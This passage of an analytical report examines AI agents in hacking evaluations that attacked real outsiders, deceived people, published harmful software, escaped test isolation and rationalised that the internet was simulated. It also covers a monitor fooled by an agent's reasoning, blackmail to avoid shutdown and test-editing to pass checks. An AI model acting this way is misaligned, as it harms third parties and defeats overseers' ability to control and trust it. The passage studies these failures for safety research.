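METR's catalogue also can't be used to tell how many out-of-scope actions come from defiance and how many from confusion. METR looks for agents that acted clearly against the user's intention and scores how far they knowingly went, so a case in which an agent honestly misread a vague instruction would probably not qualify.

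### Did the models know the scope?

In AISI's incident, the models may have knowingly exceeded their scope, or nobody may have given them a clear one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, leans towards blaming the set-up. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and the classifiers were turned off.

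The prompt stated only part of the scope AISI intended, and AISI used the full intended scope when it counted the 19 actions. Both facts support this view. But people rarely need a written rule to know that permission to download tools does not include permission to deceive strangers. If the models could work this out too, the gap in the prompt is a weaker excuse.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by AISI researchers on a case in which Mythos 5 acted against an open-source project during a long task. The harness periodically replaced the history of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent acted against the project and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and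 that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. It did not usually stop until the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

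Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three trials in which the agent ignored a direct prohibition, and a 12% rate is alarming. But in the other 22 trials, that one explicit rule kept the agent in scope, which 16 relevant facts had failed to do. A clearer prompt might well have prevented much of the original incident. This supports the practical advice of those who blame the set-up, though not the idea that the model was unable to tell what was in scope, because it gave the right answer when asked.

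Six of the seven models that the researchers compared often continued even in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never continued. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

One explanation for the gap is that the agents often didn't raise the question themselves. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In decision-table terms, many of these agents may have chosen without including the outcome category "harms someone outside the exercise", although they could supply it when asked.

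When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often argued that this person was a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use them. It also argued, circularly, that the exercise must have a solution, that the attack was the only route left, and that the maintainer must therefore belong to the exercise.

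All the invalid arguments were for carrying on, and Mythos 5 used them more than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that believe whatever helps them finish a task. They had no access to the details of training, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, saying that the model either "knew" or "didn't know" it was out of scope is too simple, because its view of the scope was shaped partly by what would let it finish the task.

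### The same scope, different models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises, each with a target that the instructions described as in scope. They recorded how often a model carried an attack on an outsider through to its final stage, and the main reason models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason given for not getting there |
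|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Unclear instructions can't explain the difference between 60% and 1%, since every model worked on the same exercises. The models must differ in some way, but not necessarily in their respect for the scope. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

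The last column matters as much as the rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it judged the attack to be wrong, while GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5 might score higher with more skill or better access, so capability may matter here even though the July study found no trend. Many of the shortcuts in that study were probably easy for all five models, while an attack on an outsider takes many steps, and a more capable model can get past more of the obstacles.

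Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only hacking exercises, that they took place in simulation, and that much of the evidence consists of the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. AISI was also investigating its own incident, although it has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### Greater reach brings different decisions

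An agent's access determines which decisions it has to make, as well as affecting whether its attempts succeed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) build this into a theory of when to delegate. They distinguish an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Because the agent may face different problems from the ones a person would face, someone deciding whether to delegate should compare how well they would do on their own problems with how well the agent would do on its problems.

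In the simplest example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Each may be offered a box with an unknown payoff, and can either open it or leave it for a payoff of zero. Bob has access to two boxes that Alice doesn't.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average payoff if opened | Choice | Who may be offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
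| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, when she chooses for herself. If she delegates to Bob and receives the payoffs, she expects (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. She should delegate, even though Bob's judgement is no better than hers. Herrmann and colleagues use a more complicated score that also penalizes missed gains, and she should delegate under that score too. Alice could pay Bob a modest fee and still benefit, so his interests need not match hers perfectly.

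Herrmann and colleagues note that more reach can also make things much worse. Suppose Bob gains access to a sixth box that costs Alice 10 but pays him a private commission, and he opens it. Alice's expected payoff from delegating falls to (9.5 − 10)/6, or about −0.08, and she would do better on her own. Bob may always have been willing to take such a commission, but he never had the opportunity with five boxes, so Alice could not have learned this from his record.

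Likewise, an agent on an isolated network never has to decide whether to deceive a stranger to finish its task, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave with internet access. New access creates decisions that the designer may never have thought about. This danger differs from the one in the room-cleaning example, where a new option for the same task exposed an error in the proxy.

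Herrmann and colleagues also prove that delegating every possible decision to an agent is rational only if the person delegating would come to share the agent's preferences between actions after learning its beliefs and values. Delegating a limited range of decisions can be rational with much less agreement. AISI considerably widened the range of decisions its agents could make by giving them internet access, but its prompt still described a contest on a few simulated networks.

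The theory has two drawbacks as a practical guide. It assumes that both parties maximize expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true in practice. It also requires an estimate of which problems the agent will meet, and nobody can estimate that well for an agent with access to a command line and the internet.

Restricting access makes that estimate easier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring runs as they happen and reassessed its test design. AISI now intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. An agent that can contact only a handful of download sites can still run more programs than anyone could list, but a person can think through most of the ways it could affect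 outsiders.

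## A false statement about the world: Claude models told they were in a simulation

Restricting an agent's access protects outsiders only if the restriction works. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, although their machines could reach the real internet. The models then gained unauthorized access to systems unrelated to the exercise.

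Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three of the incidents. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The review missed some transcripts (records of a model's reasoning, actions and results), and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four incidents and reports experiments on the first three.

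All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open without either knowing. The models did not have to break out, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction on this point. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers used in released products.

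None of the prompts named the systems in scope or limited where the models could look for the flag. The statement about internet access was a claim about the world, but it also took the place of a rule, because someone who believes an agent has no internet access sees no reason to forbid the agent to use it. The models could reach the internet, and nobody had decided whether they were allowed to use it.

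### What each model concluded and did

Seven runs were involved, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it concluded about the outside systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing more software |
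| An internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, set up for other competitors | Broke into one company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
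| An early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |

Three of the models turned to outside systems after failing to solve the exercise as intended. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against the right target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, and a fault in the harness kept it from ending the task.

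Only Mythos 5 and the internal research model concluded that the internet was a simulation. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. The same false statement thus led to different world models, none of which gave the agent a reason to leave outsiders alone.

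### How a false premise can survive the evidence

An agent that starts with a false belief should correct it as evidence comes in. Suppose it begins with a 1% probability that it has reached the real internet, and each independent observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten observations, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 91%. If the agent treats the prompt as certainly true, the probability starts at zero and stays there.

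An agent can also keep believing the premise by assuming that the simulation is good enough to produce anything it might see. Every observation is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the 1% never changes. This assumption can be reasonable. As Anthropic noted in July, designers of hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of the exercise.

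Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet. It remarked that one site's defences against bots seemed like those of the real internet. In its reasoning before the next action, it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. One reason was that it did not recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections, although these organizations were genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them. When outside security scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the simulation.

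To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and didn't address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

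This difference doesn't prove that the model was biased. The copies had not read the false statement in the prompt, and anyone who trusts that statement should interpret the same evidence differently. The copies also had to answer a question that the original model could ignore.

Changes in the model's stated view during the run are harder to excuse, because the false statement stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, at about action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the software, at about action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing. The model's stated view also changed when a summary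 replaced its history. The figure fell to almost zero after the first replacement and jumped to about 40% after the second.

The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary replies and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less after the researchers asked the same question.

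Suppose, for illustration, that finding the flag is worth 1 and harming outsiders is worth −100. At a 5% chance of harm, the expected value of continuing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the agent should stop. It should continue only if the chance is below about 1%. Lowering the estimated chance of harm can therefore change the decision in the same way as caring less about the harm, so it can be hard for an observer to tell whether the agent has a bad world model or a bad objective.

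Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that describes that activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor based on another Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the reasoning's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

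### Cues, a plain statement and a reminder

Anthropic replayed parts of the run to learn what might have stopped Mythos 5. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited it and had the model continue from there many times. In replays longer than one turn, another Claude model made up the results of Mythos 5's actions.

In one experiment, the researchers added cues that the internet was real or simulated, such as genuine-looking or fake security certificates. They did this at two points, once while the model was exploring its surroundings and once when it was about to commit to its plan. At the later point, realistic cues raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour barely changed:

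| Point in the run | Replays in which Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise, across all types of cue |
|---|---|
| While exploring | About 74% to 89% |
| When about to commit to the plan | About 45% |

The researchers then told the model, in a single line added to a tool result, that the machine it had reached was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route after that, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

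This result counts somewhat in the model's favour, because the weaker cues could have come from an elaborate simulation, but the explicit line was hard to reconcile with one. Such a line is not a dependable remedy, however. In the replays of AISI's incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack even after Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 clarifications about the real internet and the real person it was targeting.

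A further experiment used an instruction instead of a fact. At points close to harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message that limited the model to the systems, services and accounts named in its task. The researchers varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the harmful action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
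| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, because a few turns of the model's own activity weakened the instruction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the runs by Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

The experiment doesn't show whether a statement of scope at the start would have prevented the incident. Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and an instruction that loses half its effect within two turns might have little effect after a thousand. But the reminders came when the model was already pursuing its plan, and with a clear rule from the beginning, it might never have started.

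In all the replays, a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript, and invented tool results may differ from what the real systems would have returned. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the output and could not check every label by hand. It therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### A model that stopped, but seldom stopped again

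The internal research model tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. It used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the question and ran its own tests. The results were mixed. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies arrived so fast that they seemed to come from a nearby machine. It concluded that it was in a replica of the internet.

Anthropic again found a gap when it showed the evidence in isolation to a separate copy of the model. The copy judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the original had judged 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. If it saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the systems it had found, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

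Much later, after it had broken into the outside company's system, the model recognized the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, because the newest of the three models it had then examined was the only one to stop on its own. For the September report, Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off |
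|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A fictional company name or other clearly fake details | 0% |
| Its reasoning starts with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Its reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning starts with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The original decision to stop may therefore have been lucky. The degree of luck depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions all depended on the same mistaken assumption, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

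The last row shows that this model's behaviour depended on its world model. When the researchers put the right conclusion into its reasoning, it always backed off, but the experiment doesn't show how to get the model to reach that conclusion itself. When they asked the model directly whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that its present targets were simulated.

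The model was also more willing to admit fault than Mythos 5. When the researchers suggested that it had judged the evidence unfairly, it at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of answers it concluded that its surroundings were real after all. But the question was leading, and Anthropic found that the wording of such questions affects the answers. The model was also more likely to give up when the researchers offered it a way to end the task without penalty.

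### A real target and an assumed permission

Opus 4.7 had a more accurate world model than either of them, but it attacked all the same. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, it said that the target was a real operating company. In 75% it also said that it had permission to access the system. Asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave these average probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability |
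|---|---|
| A real company that had an arrangement with the organizers | 47% |
| A system built for the exercise | 27% |
| A real company unrelated to the exercise | 25% |

By the model's own estimate, there was a one-in-four chance that it was attacking an outsider. Its only evidence of an arrangement was the matching name and the fact that it could reach the company's website from the exercise. In effect, it treated an action it could take as one it was allowed to take. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. Without being asked, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

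Anthropic tested which kind of information would make a difference:

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past its protections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

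The business record had little effect because Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. Its mistake was about what it was permitted to do, and the notices corrected that. A sentence about scope would probably have helped this agent, but a better description of the physical world would not have.

The early Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. When asked follow-up questions, it always said that it had permission, and it never rated it most likely that its target was an unrelated outsider. Anthropic has examined this run less closely because it found the incident later and the model is older.

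### Tests on newer models

To see whether newer models would behave better, Anthropic placed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the older transcripts, just before harmful actions, and gave each model one turn. The table shows approximately how often each model did not take the harmful action.

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
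| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

A model that continues another model's history for one turn may behave differently in its own run. Anthropic therefore built simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Another language model, called the auditor, simulated the environment and tried to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

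Both are large improvements on Mythos 5, but not part of a steady trend. Four other models had lower rates than either: Sonnet 5 at 12%, Opus 4.6 at 21%, Opus 4.7 at 22% and Sonnet 4.6 at 27%. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank its models precisely, because the results depend on how the auditor works.

The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but argued that the people it met were bots or actors.

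In these tests, unlike the original incidents, the models were right that they were in a simulation. If a badly written message from a supposed human gave the simulation away, the conclusion was justified, and the run reveals little about how the model would treat real people. But a model that decides it is in a simulation whenever a task becomes difficult could produce the same record. Any safe test of this kind has the same weakness, because researchers can't put real outsiders at risk. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute over AISI's incident, with Anthropic and AISI disagreeing about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test.

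### An operational failure or a misaligned model?

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said that the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable, and that naming the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Even then, it criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone.

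By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed poor operational security, together with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that the false statement and the company name that matched a real one, both part of the set-up, had contributed.

The September report focuses on the models and attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning (they interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic concedes that in July it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said. It still thinks that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented the incidents.

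The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain, because one partner had built all four exercises. It also says Mythos 5 behaved exactly as instructed, on a false premise that it defended against contrary evidence. The claim about the false premise fits the experiments better than the claim about instructions. Anthropic had instructed the model to find a flag, but nobody had instructed it to treat strangers' computers as part of the exercise.

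The July and September explanations can both be right, because they partly answer different questions. An engineer asking what would have prevented the harm can point to the open connection, while someone asking how a trustworthy agent would have behaved can point to the agents' reasoning. The explanations still differ over who fixed the world model on which the agents acted.

On the operational reading, Anthropic and Irregular fixed the models' world model by supplying a false description. The models then optimized within it, much as McCarthy's puzzle solver might plan around a missing bridge. The strongest evidence is that correcting the description sometimes worked. One plain line stopped Mythos 5's original plan, and the internal research model always backed off once it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real.

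The alignment reading is that the prompt supplied only a starting point, and the models held on to the false picture because it let them continue. The decline in Mythos 5's acknowledgements of possible harm supports this reading, as does its lack of response to realistic cues. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case, because it dropped the idea that everything was simulated and instead assumed an arrangement between the company and the organizers that nobody had mentioned.

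Training may have contributed to both. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines the models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were, so those episodes would not have taught it that the assumption could be false.

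Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries. It chose the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because the tasks seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. The released model had a median score of 4 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, while a comparison version trained on more of these tasks had a median of 2. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and the mild forms of biased reasoning it saw did not become more common as training went on.

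Almost all the evidence for the September reading comes from Anthropic, which built the models and wrote the prompts. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend, and gives METR access to further transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers also have employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

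Two METR reviews from the autumn of 2026 are separate from that investigation, and neither independently tests Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about the automation of AI research.

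Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt that what it sees is real. The instruction still applies, and the model can follow it without first working out whether its environment is real. A model can still argue its way out of following an instruction. In Anthropic's later tests of biased reasoning, one argument for evading an explicit ban was that publishing harmful software in a public library did not really count as attacking the library.

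## Tasks that leave no acceptable option

An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" can leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. The agent then needs an acceptable way to stop. A human contractor can call the client and stop work, but an agent can stop only if its harness accepts a final answer or provides a quit command. If every declared action ends in failure, an agent that keeps optimizing has a reason to look for undeclared actions.

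### A command for abandoning the task

In the Claude incidents, the internal research model's target machine shut down partway through the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run to see whether the model would end the task if given the option. The added instructions let it do so with a command, without penalty, if it believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification.

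The model always abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In replays from a later point, when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. By then it had begun looking for other routes to the flag, and the lower rate is consistent with the momentum effect Anthropic saw with reminders about scope. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the command, because the new text also told the model that quitting was allowed and would carry no penalty.

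A way to quit a task also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognized that its task had become impossible and used the command it had been given for aborting, but the faulty harness did not carry it out. The model tried to give up seven more times.

AISI saw similar persistence when it accidentally misconfigured one of its hacking exercises, making the exercise unsolvable. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

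In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved before.

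OpenAI says only that some of the tasks may have no known solution, which does not mean they cannot be solved. Most of the agents had also already obtained the right answer by cheating. Many kept going for days because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would check how they had found it. These agents could have submitted their answers and finished, but they thought that would count as failure.

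### Adding an option to the same task

Experiments can change an agent's options while keeping its task the same. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) revisits simulated scenarios from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The designers had left no acceptable way to prevent the shutdown, though a model could still let it happen.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that added one option to the blackmail scenario, a tool for reporting a concern instead of acting on it. With this escalation channel, the rate of harmful actions across ten models fell from 38.73% to 1.21%.

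The ImpossibleBench programming tasks test for a less dramatic kind of misconduct. Zhong and colleagues started with tasks that models could solve and had a language model alter the tests. In one version, it changed a single expected result, so a function whose correct output was 4 had to return 5 to pass. In the other, it added a contradictory test, so the same function had to return both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone.

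The benchmark contains 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 shorter problems, each in both versions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the shorter problems with one changed result.

The prompt already instructed models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the harness kept returning the failed tests and prompting for another attempt, so stopping did not end the task. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that a model could use to request human intervention. Submitting it ended the run immediately.

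Gomez's 2026 experiment used nine solvable programming problems whose checkers reject some correct answers or contain wrong data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each set of conditions. Gomez varied whether the models had an escalation tool and whether they had a written policy against editing the tests or hardcoding answers (writing in the expected outputs instead of computing them).

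| Task and models | What the researchers added | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario, ten models | Escalation channel | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Contradictory tests, GPT-5 | Phrase that ends the run and requests a human | 54% | 9% |
| Contradictory tests, o3 | The same phrase | 49% | 12% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | Escalation channel | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | Written policy | 23.6% | 9.7% |
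| Faulty checkers, eight models | Both | 23.6% | 5.3% |

The exits did not help every model. The phrase had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which without it cheated on 50% of the repairs with contradictory tests. In Gomez's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more when given only the channel or only the policy, and less when given both.

On the faulty checkers, the channel alone achieved less than the policy alone. Even that effect can't be attributed entirely to the new action, because the prompt that introduced the tool also said that escalating "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the option from that of the advice.

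The models could also have reported the fault without a tool, by mentioning it in their submitted answers. In 44.3% of 1,800 runs, a monitor found signs in their reasoning or code comments that they had noticed a problem, but they mentioned one in their answers in only 11.8%. They used the escalation tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Gomez summarizes this as "availability is not use". Bonagiri and colleagues similarly found that models told they could quit risky tasks had a "compulsion to act", which clear instructions about when to quit could partly overcome.

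### Is the menu to blame?

If adding one option removes most of the misconduct, the misconduct may be caused by the lack of an acceptable option. If so, researchers who give a model no acceptable option learn little about how it would behave with one. The blackmail result is good evidence for this, as is the research model's quick use of the command for quitting. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, although these change the instructions as well as the options.

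Adding an option to quit could not have changed the behaviour of an agent that cared only about passing the tests. Suppose passing is worth 1 and failing or quitting is worth 0. If cheating works half the time, its expected value is 0.5, so the agent cheats whether or not it can quit. Yet GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 45 percentage points, so something besides the test result must have affected its choices. The new phrase gave it a way to act on that.

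Models also behave very differently when they face the same menu. Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated jobs in software and data engineering that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% |
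| Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

The same eight models were also given a task with no honest solution, in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. None of them attacked the simulated company. Given the same options, a variant of Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs because Anthropic had deliberately trained that variant in environments that encourage cheating.

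Agents also misbehave when an honest option is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. A prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In Gomez's main experiment, agents edited the tests in 95 runs, and in 70 of those they had already solved the task honestly and correctly.

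An acceptable way out does not protect an agent from every bad argument, either. *The Troy Moment* gave three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, seven tasks from ImpossibleBench along with options to stop, refuse, ask for clarification or escalate to a human. In 46 runs without any misleading message, none of them edited the protected tests. This is encouraging, but if the true rate were 6%, 46 independent runs would still produce no edits about one time in seventeen. Single agents edited the tests in three other runs, each time after a message falsely claimed that somebody had authorized the change.

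A model's internal activity may be one link between a blocked task and cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories, none of them about cheating, to find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three open-weight models, this pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated.

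Reducing the signal moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further made the model misread failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures. A blocked task may therefore push a model towards cheating, but in GPT-OSS-20B something else determined whether it cheated or failed honestly.

### Should a sound agent refuse whatever the menu?

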